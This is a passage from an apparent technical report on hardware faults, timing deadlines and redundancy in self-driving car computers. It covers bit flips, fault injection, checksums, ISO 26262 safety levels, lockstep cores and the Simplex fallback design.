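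The advantage over other methods may be smaller than 32%. Planaria's type of scheduler is designed for data-centre chips that receive about ten requests a second or fewer, so it is a weak baseline at a car's request rates. The tile counts also do not include the timetable, which Zhang and colleagues tested only separately. All the results come from simulations that assume memory controllers serve urgent requests first.

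ADS-Tile also isn't designed to finish early. With enough tiles, the Planaria method cut the 99th-percentile delay for driving to 30 milliseconds, while ADS-Tile's stayed close to the deadline. Zhang and colleagues value a predictable delay over a short one, but at 100 km/h, receiving a planned path 70 milliseconds sooner lets the car brake 1.9 metres earlier.

### Is a small share of late results acceptable?

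A 99th-percentile deadline allows one result in 100 to be late. Zhang and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that a separate function can stop the car. But at ten paths a second, the deadline allows a late path every ten seconds on average. The car would be unusable if the function stopped it each time, so the function has to ignore isolated late results.

Isolated late results do little harm, because the car can follow its previous path until the next one arrives. Several in a row are more dangerous. If 1% of results were late, independently of each other, three in a row would occur about once in a million times. But a crowded street stays crowded for many seconds, and the networks may be slow throughout. If all the late results fall in the busiest 5% of driving, 20% of results are late during that time. Even if those are independent of each other, three in a row then occur about once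 in 125 times.

The 1% is an average over all driving, so it does not show these clusters, which are likely to occur when the most people are near the car. It also depends on the traffic recordings that engineers used to estimate run times, and an unusual scene may take longer to process than anything in them.

Engineers of hard real-time systems, such as airbags, require a program to meet every deadline. They object to relying on a separate stopping function because it has a deadline too. If it shares a chip with the driving networks, the overload that delays the planned path can also delay the emergency stop. At least that function therefore needs a proven worst-case time, and showing that it meets a high percentage of its deadlines is not enough.

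Extending this requirement to the driving networks would make them unusable on current chips. Reading the weights of XPeng's model takes about 3 milliseconds at the Orin's peak bandwidth, but over 600 milliseconds at the guaranteed rate. The second figure is extremely pessimistic because it assumes that every request on the chip goes to the same memory bank. To calculate a tighter bound, engineers would need to know how every other program uses the memory. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right to accept some late results from large networks, but their argument about the stopping function does not show that 1% is few enough.

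A stricter limit would address clusters of late results. Zhang and Ma cap the share of late results in every window of consecutive runs, and a system may exceed that cap only with a small, stated probability. Under this limit, an hour of punctual results on an empty motorway would not make up for ten seconds with many late results at a crossing.

The stopping function can meet a hard deadline if it is simple and has its own hardware, like the radar and sonar braking in Yu and colleagues' shuttles.

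## What happens when the chip computes a wrong value?

A driving network adds up billions of products for each frame, so one wrong product rarely changes the result. But *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a single fault that changed a network's steering angle from 157 degrees to −46 degrees.

### Soft errors, defects and ageing

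A soft error is a temporary flip of a bit, for example when a neutron from cosmic radiation strikes a memory cell. The circuit is undamaged, and the cell works normally again once the chip writes a new value to it. A permanent defect, such as a badly formed wire, lasts for the life of the chip, but it may cause errors only at certain temperatures, voltages or inputs. Ageing creates new defects, because transistors slow down with heat and use until a signal arrives too late.

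Any of these faults can leave the program's result unchanged, make the program crash or hang, or let it finish normally with a wrong result and no warning. Engineers call the last outcome silent data corruption.

They measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, calculated the soft-error rate of a chip by adding up, for all its components,

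raw flip rate × size × probability that a flip changes the result.

One estimate of the raw rate of bit flips in chips with 16-nanometre circuits is about 20.5 FIT per megabit. One accelerator in Tesla's 2019 chip has 32 MB of memory, or 256 megabits. Without protection, that memory would have about 5,250 FIT, or one flip in 190,000 hours. If 3.5 million cars each drove for an hour a day, they would have about 18 flips a day in total.

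The strictest level of the car safety standard ISO 26262 allows a driving chip fewer than 10 FIT from soft errors, according to *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the 2017 study. If this memory were the only source of errors, at most one bit flip in 525 could be allowed to cause a failure.

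*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres have defects that the manufacturers' tests missed, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption. Of the chips that Google sent back for analysis, 29% had passed the manufacturer's tests when new and failed the same tests later, usually long before normal ageing would explain it. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's account of adding AMD chips to its data centres, lists silent data corruption among the failures its engineers had to resolve.

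Google's defective machine-learning accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 1,100 hours. If car chips had the same defect rate, 3.5 million cars with one chip each would include 3,500 defective chips, which would produce about three wrong outputs a day in total. That is fewer than the 18 flips from soft errors, but error-correcting memory can repair nearly all of those flips and cannot correct errors from a faulty multiplier. The wrong outputs would also recur in the same 3,500 cars. The true rate in cars could be lower, because car chips go through stricter tests, or higher, because they endure more heat and vibration.

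### Error-correcting memory and its gaps

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each piece of data. When the chip reads the data, a circuit compares it with the check bits. The usual code adds eight check bits to 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two.

An error-correcting code that adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data takes 12.5% more memory. But an accelerator's small buffers often deliver only 8 or 16 bits at a time, and 8 bits of data need five check bits, or 63% more memory. Designers therefore tend to protect main memory and the large on-chip memories and leave the small buffers next to the arithmetic circuits unprotected.

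The code also covers only stored data. If a multiplier produces a wrong product, the chip calculates check bits for that wrong product, so every later read appears correct. The code therefore doesn't protect the MAC circuits, their running totals, the vector unit or the control circuits that decide which data goes where. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) adds that the code typically cannot correct several flipped bits in the same piece of data.

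The damage from a bit flip depends on how often the accelerator reuses the affected number. In the example layer on Tesla's chip, a flip in a running total changes one cell of the output, while a flip in a stored weight changes all 61,440 cells of an output channel. A flip in the main-memory copy of the weights can affect every frame for the rest of the journey, until the computer reloads the network.

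### One flipped bit in two number formats

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its size is

1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127).

The number 0.5, or 2⁻¹, has a stored exponent of 126 (01111110 in binary). Flipping the top bit changes the exponent to 254 (11111110), and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

An 8-bit integer format stores a number as a count of steps. With a step of 0.01, 0.50 is stored as the integer 50, or 00110010. The top bit of a signed integer counts as −128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 gives 50 − 128 = −78, which represents −0.78.

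| Format | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit floating point with eight exponent bits | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit floating point with five exponent bits | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer with a step of 0.01 | −0.78 |

Most other flips in a floating-point number do little harm. The next six exponent bits of 0.5 are already 1, so flipping any of them makes the number smaller, and flipping a fraction bit changes it by at most half its value. Geissler and colleagues found this pattern is typical, because the weights of a trained network lie close to zero. In their tests on ResNet-50, an image classifier, 99.8% of the silent errors from bit flips in the weights came from the top exponent bit.

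A format with a smaller range therefore limits the damage. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit formats that differ only in the position of the binary point. One can represent numbers up to about two million, and the other up to 32. For the image classifier AlexNet, the failure rate of the arithmetic circuits was 0.42 FIT with the wide range and 0.002 FIT with the narrow one.

By the same reasoning, 8-bit integers are safer. An error in the top bit of one of Tesla's 30-bit running totals changes it by 537 million, but the vector unit then clips the result to the 8-bit range, so the output is wrong by at most the width of that range. The disadvantage is that a program can easily recognise 1.7 × 10³⁸ as an error but not −0.78, which looks like any other value in the network.

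### The first large fault-injection studies

Natural soft errors are too rare to study directly, so researchers cause them on purpose, a method called fault injection. Putting a chip in a particle beam is realistic but gives little information about how an error spreads inside the chip, according to *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025). Most studies instead flip bits in a simulation or in software.

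Li and colleagues simulated accelerators running four image classifiers. They flipped one bit in each run and did 3,000 runs for each hardware component. They counted a silent error when the network's top-ranked label changed, in one case from truck to bird.

They also examined the buffers of Eyeriss, a research accelerator, scaled up to 16-nanometre circuits and using 16-bit numbers. The buffers that hold weights had a failure rate of 3.0 FIT with AlexNet and 3.9 with NiN, a classifier with 12 layers. The arithmetic circuits had rates of only 0.002 and 0.004, because they hold far fewer bits and use each value once. With ConvNet, a small network of five layers, the weight buffers reached 63 FIT. Two-thirds of the bit flips in those buffers changed the label, because a small network has few later layers to reduce the effect of an error.

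The rates for the weight buffers may be too low. They match the published formula only for 168 processing elements, but the scaled-up design has 1,344. With all 1,344, AlexNet's rate would be about 24 FIT, which exceeds the limit for a whole chip.

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested complete driving systems in simulators with a tool called DriveFI, because a wrong label does not always cause an accident. The researchers first flipped random bits in the GPU running Nvidia's driving software. In 1.9% of 2,400 runs, this silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and in 7.35% the software crashed or hung, but the car was never in danger. New sensor data soon replaced the wrong result, and the control program smoothed out sudden changes. With so few runs, as many as one flip in 800 could still be dangerous.

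They then looked for the worst moments in Baidu's Apollo software. They defined 41 ways to corrupt an output of a program, such as setting the throttle to its maximum or removing an obstacle from the list. Trying all of these at each of the 2,400 moments in one scenario would have taken 615 days. DriveFI instead used a statistical model of how each output affects the car's motion one step later. For every moment and every corruption, it estimated

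safety margin = free distance − stopping distance

and kept the cases where the margin was positive before the fault and zero or negative after it.

In less than four hours, DriveFI found 561 such faults in three scenarios, and full simulation confirmed 460 of them as hazards. They occurred at only 68 of the 7,200 moments, for example when a pedestrian first appeared or the car started to brake. Random injection of single faults found no hazards. By these numbers, a random search would need about 640 runs, or four days of simulation, to find one hazard.

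DriveFI's result shows when a car is vulnerable, but not how often a failing chip would cause an accident. The 561 faults were extreme values written directly into the outputs of programs, and a flipped bit deep inside a network rarely changes the outputs that much.

### Transformers, driving boards and production GPUs

Later studies of image networks confirmed that most single errors do not change the network's output. The 2025 retrospective collects results in which between 0.09% and 1.6% of injected errors did. The studies injected different kinds of errors, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

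Transformers show a similar pattern. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers of an Nvidia data-centre GPU while it ran six language models with up to 3.2 billion weights. One flip made 21.7% of runs go wrong on average, mostly by crashing, and eight flips made 85.6% go wrong.

Silent errors came mainly from flips in the top exponent bit of 32-bit numbers. Flipping that bit changed the output in about 24% of runs for the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. In one case, a flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Chai and colleagues also traced 11% of the silent errors to the chip writing correct values to the wrong addresses.

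Errors in normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers between other layers, changed the output in less than 2% of cases. Errors in the last layer, which chooses the next word, changed it in over 18% of cases for the smallest Qwen3 model. Chai and colleagues counted every changed word as an error, even if the meaning stayed the same. For a vision-language-action model, it matters more how much the path changes, which they did not test.

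In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) used a setup closer to a real car, running driving software on Nvidia Jetson boards connected to the CARLA simulator. They injected one, three or five bit flips into the software for perception, planning or control. Flips in the control software caused the most failed drives and flips in perception the fewest, especially in sharp turns and while overtaking. This is probably because later programs and frames can correct a perception error, while a wrong control command goes straight to the wheels.

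The control program is also the smallest, so protecting it by running it on lockstep cores takes little extra computing. An end-to-end network combines perception and planning, which leaves fewer separate programs that could filter out an error. Yuan and Kurdahi tested a simple end-to-end steering network, but only with dropped camera frames, so their results do not show how it responds to flipped bits.

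All of these experiments imitate soft errors. In the Nvidia study *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that defects leave a different pattern. They simulated a production data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, fixed one gate's signal permanently at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs. The simulations took more than three million hours of computing and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption.

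| Corrupted values | Share |
|---|---|
| Became zero | 50.7% |
| Became another ordinary but wrong number | 48.3% |
| Became infinite or "not a number" | 1.0% |

Of the wrong numbers with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had only one, and the exponent bits were affected least. Faults in control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks.

The zeros are partly a product of the test, because the output memory contained zeros at the start and a faulty control circuit often prevented the chip from writing to it. In a car, that memory might still hold results from an earlier frame, which would be harder to notice because they would look like a plausible street scene.

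### Clipping values to a learned range

The simplest defence against very large errors is to limit the values each layer can output. Engineers run the trained network on training images and record the smallest and largest values each layer produces. They add a step after certain layers that replaces anything outside this range with the nearest limit. In ResNet-50, the upper limits lie between 1 and 45, depending on the layer, so a faulty value of 10³⁸ becomes 45 at most. The value is still wrong, but the network can often tolerate an error of that size.

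Chen and colleagues tested this method, called Ranger, on eight networks. The table shows the share of injected faults that caused a silent error.

| Networks | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Driving networks | 23.76% | 2.49% |

Clipping increased computation by 0.53% and did not reduce accuracy. In the steering example, it brought the angle back to 156.91 degrees, close to the correct value of 156.58. Normal images seldom exceed the limits. With VGG16, another classifier, only 5 of 50,000 did.

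The driving networks improved less, and one fault in 40 still caused a silent error. A classifier gives the right answer as long as the correct label keeps the highest score, but a steering angle changes with every error in the numbers that produce it.

A program can also use the limits to raise an alarm. Li and colleagues widened the learned ranges by 10% and had the CPU check the values while the accelerator worked on the next layer. This caught 92.5% of the faults that caused silent errors, but about one in ten injected faults triggered an alarm even though it did no harm. Geissler and colleagues caught over 99% of the silent errors from flipped weights.

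These results come from the formats where the method works best. Geissler and colleagues used 32-bit floating-point numbers and mostly flipped only the sign and exponent bits. Li and colleagues left out their two narrow-range formats because errors in them rarely exceed the limits, which would also be true of an 8-bit network. Limits would also miss most of the defects that Tung and colleagues simulated, because most of those defects produce zeros, which are within the normal range of nearly every layer.

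### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum tests whether a matrix product is correct without calculating it twice. Suppose the accelerator multiplies a matrix A of inputs by a matrix B of weights:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    AB = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two sums gives

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

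Multiplying A by the row sums of B must give the row sums of AB. If the rows of AB are (19, 22) and (43, 50), those sums are 41 and 93. If a flipped bit turns the 22 into 150, the first row adds up to 169 instead of 41, which is 128 too much. The same test on the columns shows that the second column is also 128 too large. The error must be where that row and column cross, and subtracting 128 restores the 22.

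The row test adds little computation when the matrices are large. If A and B each have 96 rows and 96 columns, the product takes 884,736 MACs. The test takes 9,216 more, and about as many additions, so the total rises by roughly 2%. Engineers can calculate the row sums of the weights before they install the network, and the test then also detects a weight that later changes in memory. In attention, both matrices depend on the current image, so the chip must calculate the sums during the run.

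Checksums work best with integer arithmetic, where clipping is weakest. Integer sums are exact, so any difference between the two sums means there is an error, even if every number looks normal. Floating-point sums differ slightly because of rounding, so engineers have to allow a tolerance, and a small error within it can go undetected. Checksums also catch a block of values wrongly set to zero, unless the correct sum happens to be zero.

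The test covers only the multiplication, not the activation function or softmax, and it has to happen before the vector unit rounds the results to 8 bits. It also cannot detect an input that was already wrong. *FT-Transformer* (2025) extends the protection to a whole attention step, including the softmax. *ReaLM* (2025), which adapts checksums to language models, rates the classical method high for error detection but low for recovery efficiency. In a car, repeating a faulty calculation uses part of the 100 milliseconds, although repeating a single layer may take less than one millisecond.

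Another approach is to discard the error. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) assumes arithmetic circuits that detect a faulty sum and drop the last few products that went into it. It describes transformers trained with random gaps of this kind, at rates of up to 20%, so that they learn to work without the missing products.

### When tolerance protects the car and when it hides a fault

A network's tolerance is most useful against a brief error, because the network recalculates with each new frame. Even then, the effect can outlast the fault. In a few of Jha and colleagues' runs, the software misidentified an object for up to eight frames in a row. At their rate of 7.5 frames per second, that is about a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres.

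The same tolerance can be harmful when a fault is lasting. Suppose a defect sets one channel of an early layer to zero in every frame. The network may still recognise nearly all cars and lane markings, so the software doesn't crash and the driver notices nothing. The missing channel matters most when the evidence is already weak, as with a distant pedestrian at dusk. Later frames don't help, because they are missing the same channel.

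Researchers inject faults while a network processes ordinary images and report how often the output changes. This average can hide rare but dangerous errors. DriveFI's hazards were concentrated in fewer than 1% of the moments, so a fault that is harmless in 99.5% of frames could still be dangerous if the other 0.5% have a pedestrian in front of the car.

Clipping can make a lasting fault harder to find if the software corrects values without recording that it did so. Engineers can avoid this by counting how often each layer exceeds its limits. If a layer does so once a month, the cause is probably a soft error, but if it does so in every frame, the cause is probably a damaged circuit, a corrupted weight or camera images unlike those used in training.

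Google's experience suggests that permanent faults are harder to detect than *ReaLM* implies when it leaves them aside as relatively easy to detect. Testing before use found only 12% of the defective machines that Mitra and colleagues counted among servers of one type. Manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the chips that Google returned, in some cases because the chip was not defective. Google found about half of the defective machines by looking for suspicious events in the records of a very large fleet. A carmaker could do the same only if its cars record such events and send them in.

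A car could also run a stored picture through the network at every start and compare the output with the known answer. This test would catch a defect that affects every frame, but it lasts only a few seconds, so it would probably miss one that causes an error once in 1,100 hours. Checksums run during every frame, so they can detect a rare error when it occurs.

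## How do redundancy and safety standards deal with failing chips?

A checksum can show that a chip has computed a wrong value, but the car still needs working hardware to steer and brake. The amount of spare hardware needed depends on how bad the failure would be, which carmakers rate using ISO 26262, an international standard published in 2011 and revised in 2018. The standard covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, whether the cause is a broken part or a design mistake.

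### How a hazard gets its level

Engineers analyse the car's behaviour before they analyse the chip. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published a worked example for a generic lane-centring system, which steers a car along its lane. Its analysts applied seven prompts, such as "loss of function" and "incorrect direction", to each of 24 system functions, such as calculating the steering force. This produced 153 possible malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to at least one of five hazards, such as the car leaving its lane because the system steers too strongly.

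The engineers then rate each hazard in many driving situations on three scales:

| Scale | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E1: the situation is very rare | E4: it makes up over a tenth of driving time |
| Controllability | C1: almost any driver could avoid harm | C3: fewer than nine in ten drivers could |

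ISO 26262 has a table that turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and adding up the ratings gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is labelled QM (quality management), meaning ordinary good engineering is enough. The hazard takes the highest level it reaches in any situation.

A car that suddenly steers towards the next lane on a motorway could kill someone (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4). If almost any driver could hold the wheel and correct the car (C1), the numbers add up to 8 and the hazard gets ASIL B. Without an attentive driver, nobody can correct the car (C3), so the numbers add up to 10, the hazard gets ASIL D, and the car needs much better hardware.

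*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives examples of the lower levels. The failure of the rear lights on both sides is ASIL A, a failed rear-view camera is B, and some kinds of unintended braking are C. According to NHTSA, even a hazard with the highest severity can be rated ASIL A or QM if the situation is rare or easy to control.

### Targets for the hardware

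For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 sets three numbers, which Texas Instruments (2020) summarises.

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of dangerous failures | at most 100 FIT | at most 100 FIT | at most 10 FIT |
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |

A single-point fault causes a hazard by itself because no safety mechanism catches it. The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that comes from other faults. A latent fault, such as a broken comparison circuit that can no longer report an error, does no harm until something else fails too. The latent-fault metric is the share of the remaining failure rate that comes from faults the car or the driver would notice, or that could never contribute to the hazard.

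If a computer's safety-related parts fail at a total of 1,000 FIT, at most 1% of this, or 10 FIT, may be single-point faults at ASIL D. Of the other 990 FIT, at most 99 may be latent. At ASIL B the limits are 100 FIT and 360 FIT.

For larger chips, the coverage percentage alone is not enough. Without protection, the 32 MB memory of one Tesla accelerator would have about 5,250 FIT from bit flips. Catching 99% of them would leave 52 FIT, five times the limit for ASIL D. The memory needs more than 99.8% coverage to meet that limit, and even that would use up the whole allowance, which it shares with the sensors, the power supply and every other part that can cause the hazard.

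In a fleet of 3.5 million cars that each drive an hour a day, 10 FIT means about 13 dangerous failures a year, and 100 FIT means about 130. A dangerous failure is one where the hazard occurs, such as the car steering out of its lane, but it does not always end in a crash.

Manufacturers may justify targets other than these three. The standard's own captions, quoted by the German chipmaker Infineon, call the values a "possible source" for a target. Texas Instruments also notes that the calculation leaves out systematic faults, which come from errors in design or manufacturing. For example, an error in the layout of an accelerator would be present in every car that uses the chip but would add nothing to the FIT figure. ISO 26262 deals with such errors through rules for development, reviews and testing, which become stricter from level A to level D.

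### Lockstep cores and safety islands

Lockstep, in which two cores run the same instructions and their results are constantly compared, is the standard way for a CPU to reach the coverage that ASIL D requires. One core often runs a few cycles behind the other, so that a brief disturbance hits them at different instructions and does not cause the same error in both.

Two cores in lockstep can show that something is wrong but not which core is wrong, so the usual response is to restart them or put the system in a safe state. Carmakers can buy ready-made lockstep designs. In 2025, the testing company SGS-TÜV Saar certified a lockstep core from the chip designer Andes for ASIL D, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026). The core also has error-correcting memory and checks on the connections that carry its data.

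Lockstep halves the computing power of paired cores. Arm's *Functional Safety compute for the Software-defined Vehicle* describes cores that chip designers can configure in locked or hybrid mode. In locked mode, the cores work in pairs, and the hardware can reach ASIL D. In hybrid mode, each core runs its own program, while the circuits that the cores share stay in lockstep. Test programs run repeatedly on each core and compare its results with known answers, which is enough for ASIL B. The R-Car X5H chip has 32 cores of a type that supports both modes, so locking all of them would leave the computing power of 16.

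Test programs can miss a bit flip that happens between two tests, so Arm offers an optional circuit that detects temporary faults. A core can have a strict development process without strong fault detection. Arm lists ASIL D for the development process of its fastest car core, the Neoverse V3AE, but no level for detecting random faults. Electrek's *Tesla AI4 vs. NVIDIA Thor* names this core as the CPU of Nvidia's Thor chip. Nvidia may have added its own protection around the core.

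Arm's reference design for such a chip pairs the fast cores with a safety island, a small part of the chip with its own lockstep cores, memory, clock and power supply. The island monitors temperatures, voltages and error reports, and it can restart other parts of the chip or alert the brake unit that the main computer has failed. It often also acts as a watchdog. The driving software has to send it a signal at fixed intervals, say every 10 milliseconds, and if the signal does not arrive, the island treats the software as hung.

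A watchdog catches crashes and hangs, which were the most common harmful outcome in the bit-flip experiments with driving software and language models. It doesn't detect when a network outputs a wrong path on time. The safety island is on the same piece of silicon and circuit board as the computer it monitors, so a cracked solder joint may disable both.

Most of a driving chip falls short of ASIL D. Andreasyan and colleagues describe a typical mix on shared hardware, with braking and steering at ASIL D, perception at ASIL B, and entertainment at QM. This is allowed only if the less critical programs cannot disturb the more critical ones. Peddie's *Renesas joins the AI process club* explains that on the X5H, each memory access carries a tag showing which part of the system it came from, and circuits block any access without permission. Renesas also gave the two cores of a lockstep pair separate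 power controllers. If the cores shared a controller, a fault in it could disturb both in the same way, and comparing their outputs might show no difference.

### Two channels instead of one

Building a neural accelerator to ASIL D would be very expensive, so engineers often split the ASIL D requirement between two channels. ISO 26262 allows this practice, known as decomposition, if the channels are independent and each can prevent the hazard by itself. The two channels can be rated B and B, C and A, or D and QM.

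Decomposition relaxes the rules for development, but the limit of 10 FIT still applies to the hazard as a whole. That limit is much easier to meet when two channels have to fail together.

Suppose each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 FIT. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻¹⁴.

In the fleet of 3.5 million cars, this would happen about once in 80,000 years. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel as well. The rate of double failures is then at least

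0.01 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which is 100,000 times higher and amounts to more than one case a year in the fleet. It is still only a tenth of the limit for ASIL D. If the shared part is 10%, it uses the whole limit.

Hidden failures add less risk than failures with a shared cause. If one channel can fail without anyone noticing, the car may run on a single channel for years. Over a life of 8,000 driving hours, the average rate of double failures is then 8,000 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. That is far higher than 10⁻¹⁴, but less than a tenth of the rate when 1% of failures have a shared cause. Spending on separate power supplies and cooling can therefore improve safety more than spending on more reliable channels.

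The shared fraction is also the least certain number in the calculation. Double failures are too rare for engineers to measure it directly, so they usually estimate it from checklists of possible shared causes, such as a common clock, connector or software library.

Software is the hardest case, because two copies of the same network make the same mistakes. For such errors the shared fraction is 100%.

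### Tesla and Waymo: two whole computers

A Level 4 car cannot simply switch off when a chip fails, so both Tesla and Waymo duplicate the whole computer.

Bannon and colleagues described Tesla's 2019 computer, which has redundant power supplies and two chips, each able to serve as a backup. The cameras' fields of view overlap, and their signals reach the computer over redundant paths, so losing one path should not blind the car in any direction. One goal of the chip's design was to make parts cheap enough to duplicate.

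The two chips still share a board and a cooling system, so the overheating that owners reported in 2026 affects both at once. In a driverless car, that overheating would be the kind of shared cause of failure that dominates the calculation above.

A car can also have a second chip without using it as a reserve. Teslarati's *Tesla starts activating HW3's Autopilot Dual Redundancy in latest update* reported that greentheonly, an owner who studies Tesla's software, had found signs of the second chip becoming active in version 2019.40.50.1. Until then, the cars had apparently been driving with only one chip.

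Waymo, which revealed its arrangement in August 2026, compares its computer to two independent engines that "normally operate as one unit running full parallel workloads". If one has a fault, the other takes over. The description could mean that each engine runs all the driving software, so nothing is lost when one fails. More probably the engines divide the work, since a company that needs ever more computing power would not use half of it to duplicate the other half.

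### What can the survivor run?

If two computers share the work and each is 80% busy, together they do 1.6 computers' worth of work. When one fails, the other can do at most 1.0, so the car immediately has to drop more than a third of the work. For one computer to take over everything, both would have to stay below 50% busy in normal driving.

When a chip fails, designers can have the remaining hardware drop the work that matters least in the next minute. That could include logging, the displays and, in Waymo's case, perhaps the large vision-language model, which handles tasks that tolerate delay. The remaining hardware can also plan five times a second instead of ten, or switch to a smaller network that only needs to bring the car to a safe stop.

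A car at 100 km/h that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 14 seconds and 190 metres to stop. It has to detect what is ahead during this time, because traffic may stop or a lane may be closed. The last path its computer planned before failing covers perhaps the first five seconds.

The smaller network also has to be in the surviving computer's memory already. Loading 10 GB of weights from storage at an assumed 3 GB per second takes over three seconds, during which the car travels more than 90 metres. Keeping a reserve network in memory on both computers leaves less space for the main network, and memory has become expensive.

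Public evidence conflicts on whether Tesla's current cars, which use the AI4 computer, could still drive if one of the two chips failed. Electrek wrote in November 2025 that Tesla was "maxing out AI4" and now used both chips, which made the redundancy needed for Levels 4 and 5 less likely. It gave no source or measurement for this. But according to the fan site TeslaMagz, Tesla said in a February 2026 post that both chips run the same tasks, continuously check each other's results and can take over from each other.

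Tesla knows its own software, but the post promotes the chip and describes what the hardware is built to do, which may differ from how the latest driving software uses it. Both accounts could be partly true if Tesla duplicates a small set of essential tasks and spreads the large network over both chips. Each AI4 chip has 16 GB of memory, so a network that needed more would have to span both and could not run on either one alone. Switching off one chip in a moving car on a test track could settle the question.

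Tesla may be moving from two chips to three in its car computer. Electrek's *Tesla quietly starts shipping Model Y with new AI4.5 computer* (2026) reported that greentheonly's analysis of the software pointed to this, but Tesla had not confirmed it. A third chip could add computing power while leaving a reserve, and it could also allow voting. A disagreement between two chips doesn't show which one is wrong, but with three the car can follow the two that agree. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) considers such 2-out-of-3 designs. Voting works best when the chips calculate exactly the same thing, because different networks will nearly always plan slightly different paths, and someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a fault.

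A Level 2 car can use both chips because the driver is the backup. But if Tesla's network needs both chips for normal driving, a software update can make the same car driverless only if it includes a smaller network that can run on one chip in an emergency.

### A simple controller that overrides the network

Engineers can pair a complex, untrusted network with a simple, trusted program instead of using two similar channels. This design, called Simplex, was originally a way to test new controllers on dangerous machines. It has a high-performance controller, a safe controller with limited abilities, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge. Under ASIL decomposition, the monitor and the safe controller carry ASIL D, and the network can be QM.

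In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems on AMD chips. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems, divides each chip into two isolated domains. One runs Linux and the neural network, while the other runs the monitor and the safe controller. Only the second domain can reach the motors.

One system balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. A network with 769 parameters controlled it in normal operation, and a simple formula served as the safe controller. Nesti and colleagues calculated a region of angles and speeds from which this formula can always recover the pendulum. They described the pendulum's state with a number that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor computes this number every 2 milliseconds and switches to the safe controller when it reaches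 1. The network gets control back only when the number has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. The monitor also switches to the safe controller if the network's answer is late.

When someone gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards falling. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control. In 10,000 samples, computing the number took at most 0.4 microseconds. A full exchange with the network took at most 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4 milliseconds available.

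The guarantee is incomplete because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. To prevent this, the monitor should test the predicted next state instead of the current one. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because time and computing power on the chip were limited. They argue that their region is smaller than the true one, which gives some margin, and report that the problem never occurred in their tests.

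The other system was a small rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor. Its network set the speed and direction from three lidar distances. The rover used its camera only to recognise a sign at the end. The monitor used only the lidar. It capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second when the nearest obstacle was fairly close and at 1 metre per second when the obstacle was closer, and it stopped the rover when the obstacle was very near. A person then had to approve the restart.

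The rover stopped in time when driven at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. To imitate a cyberattack, the researchers doubled the speed that the network could request. The rover began to weave, but the monitor limited its speed near the walls, and the rover still reached the end without a stop.

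These results show that the mechanism works on simple machines. Both networks were small enough to run on CPU cores without an accelerator or heavy memory traffic, and the corridor had no oncoming cars. Because both domains share one chip, the design protects against a bad network but not against a failed chip.

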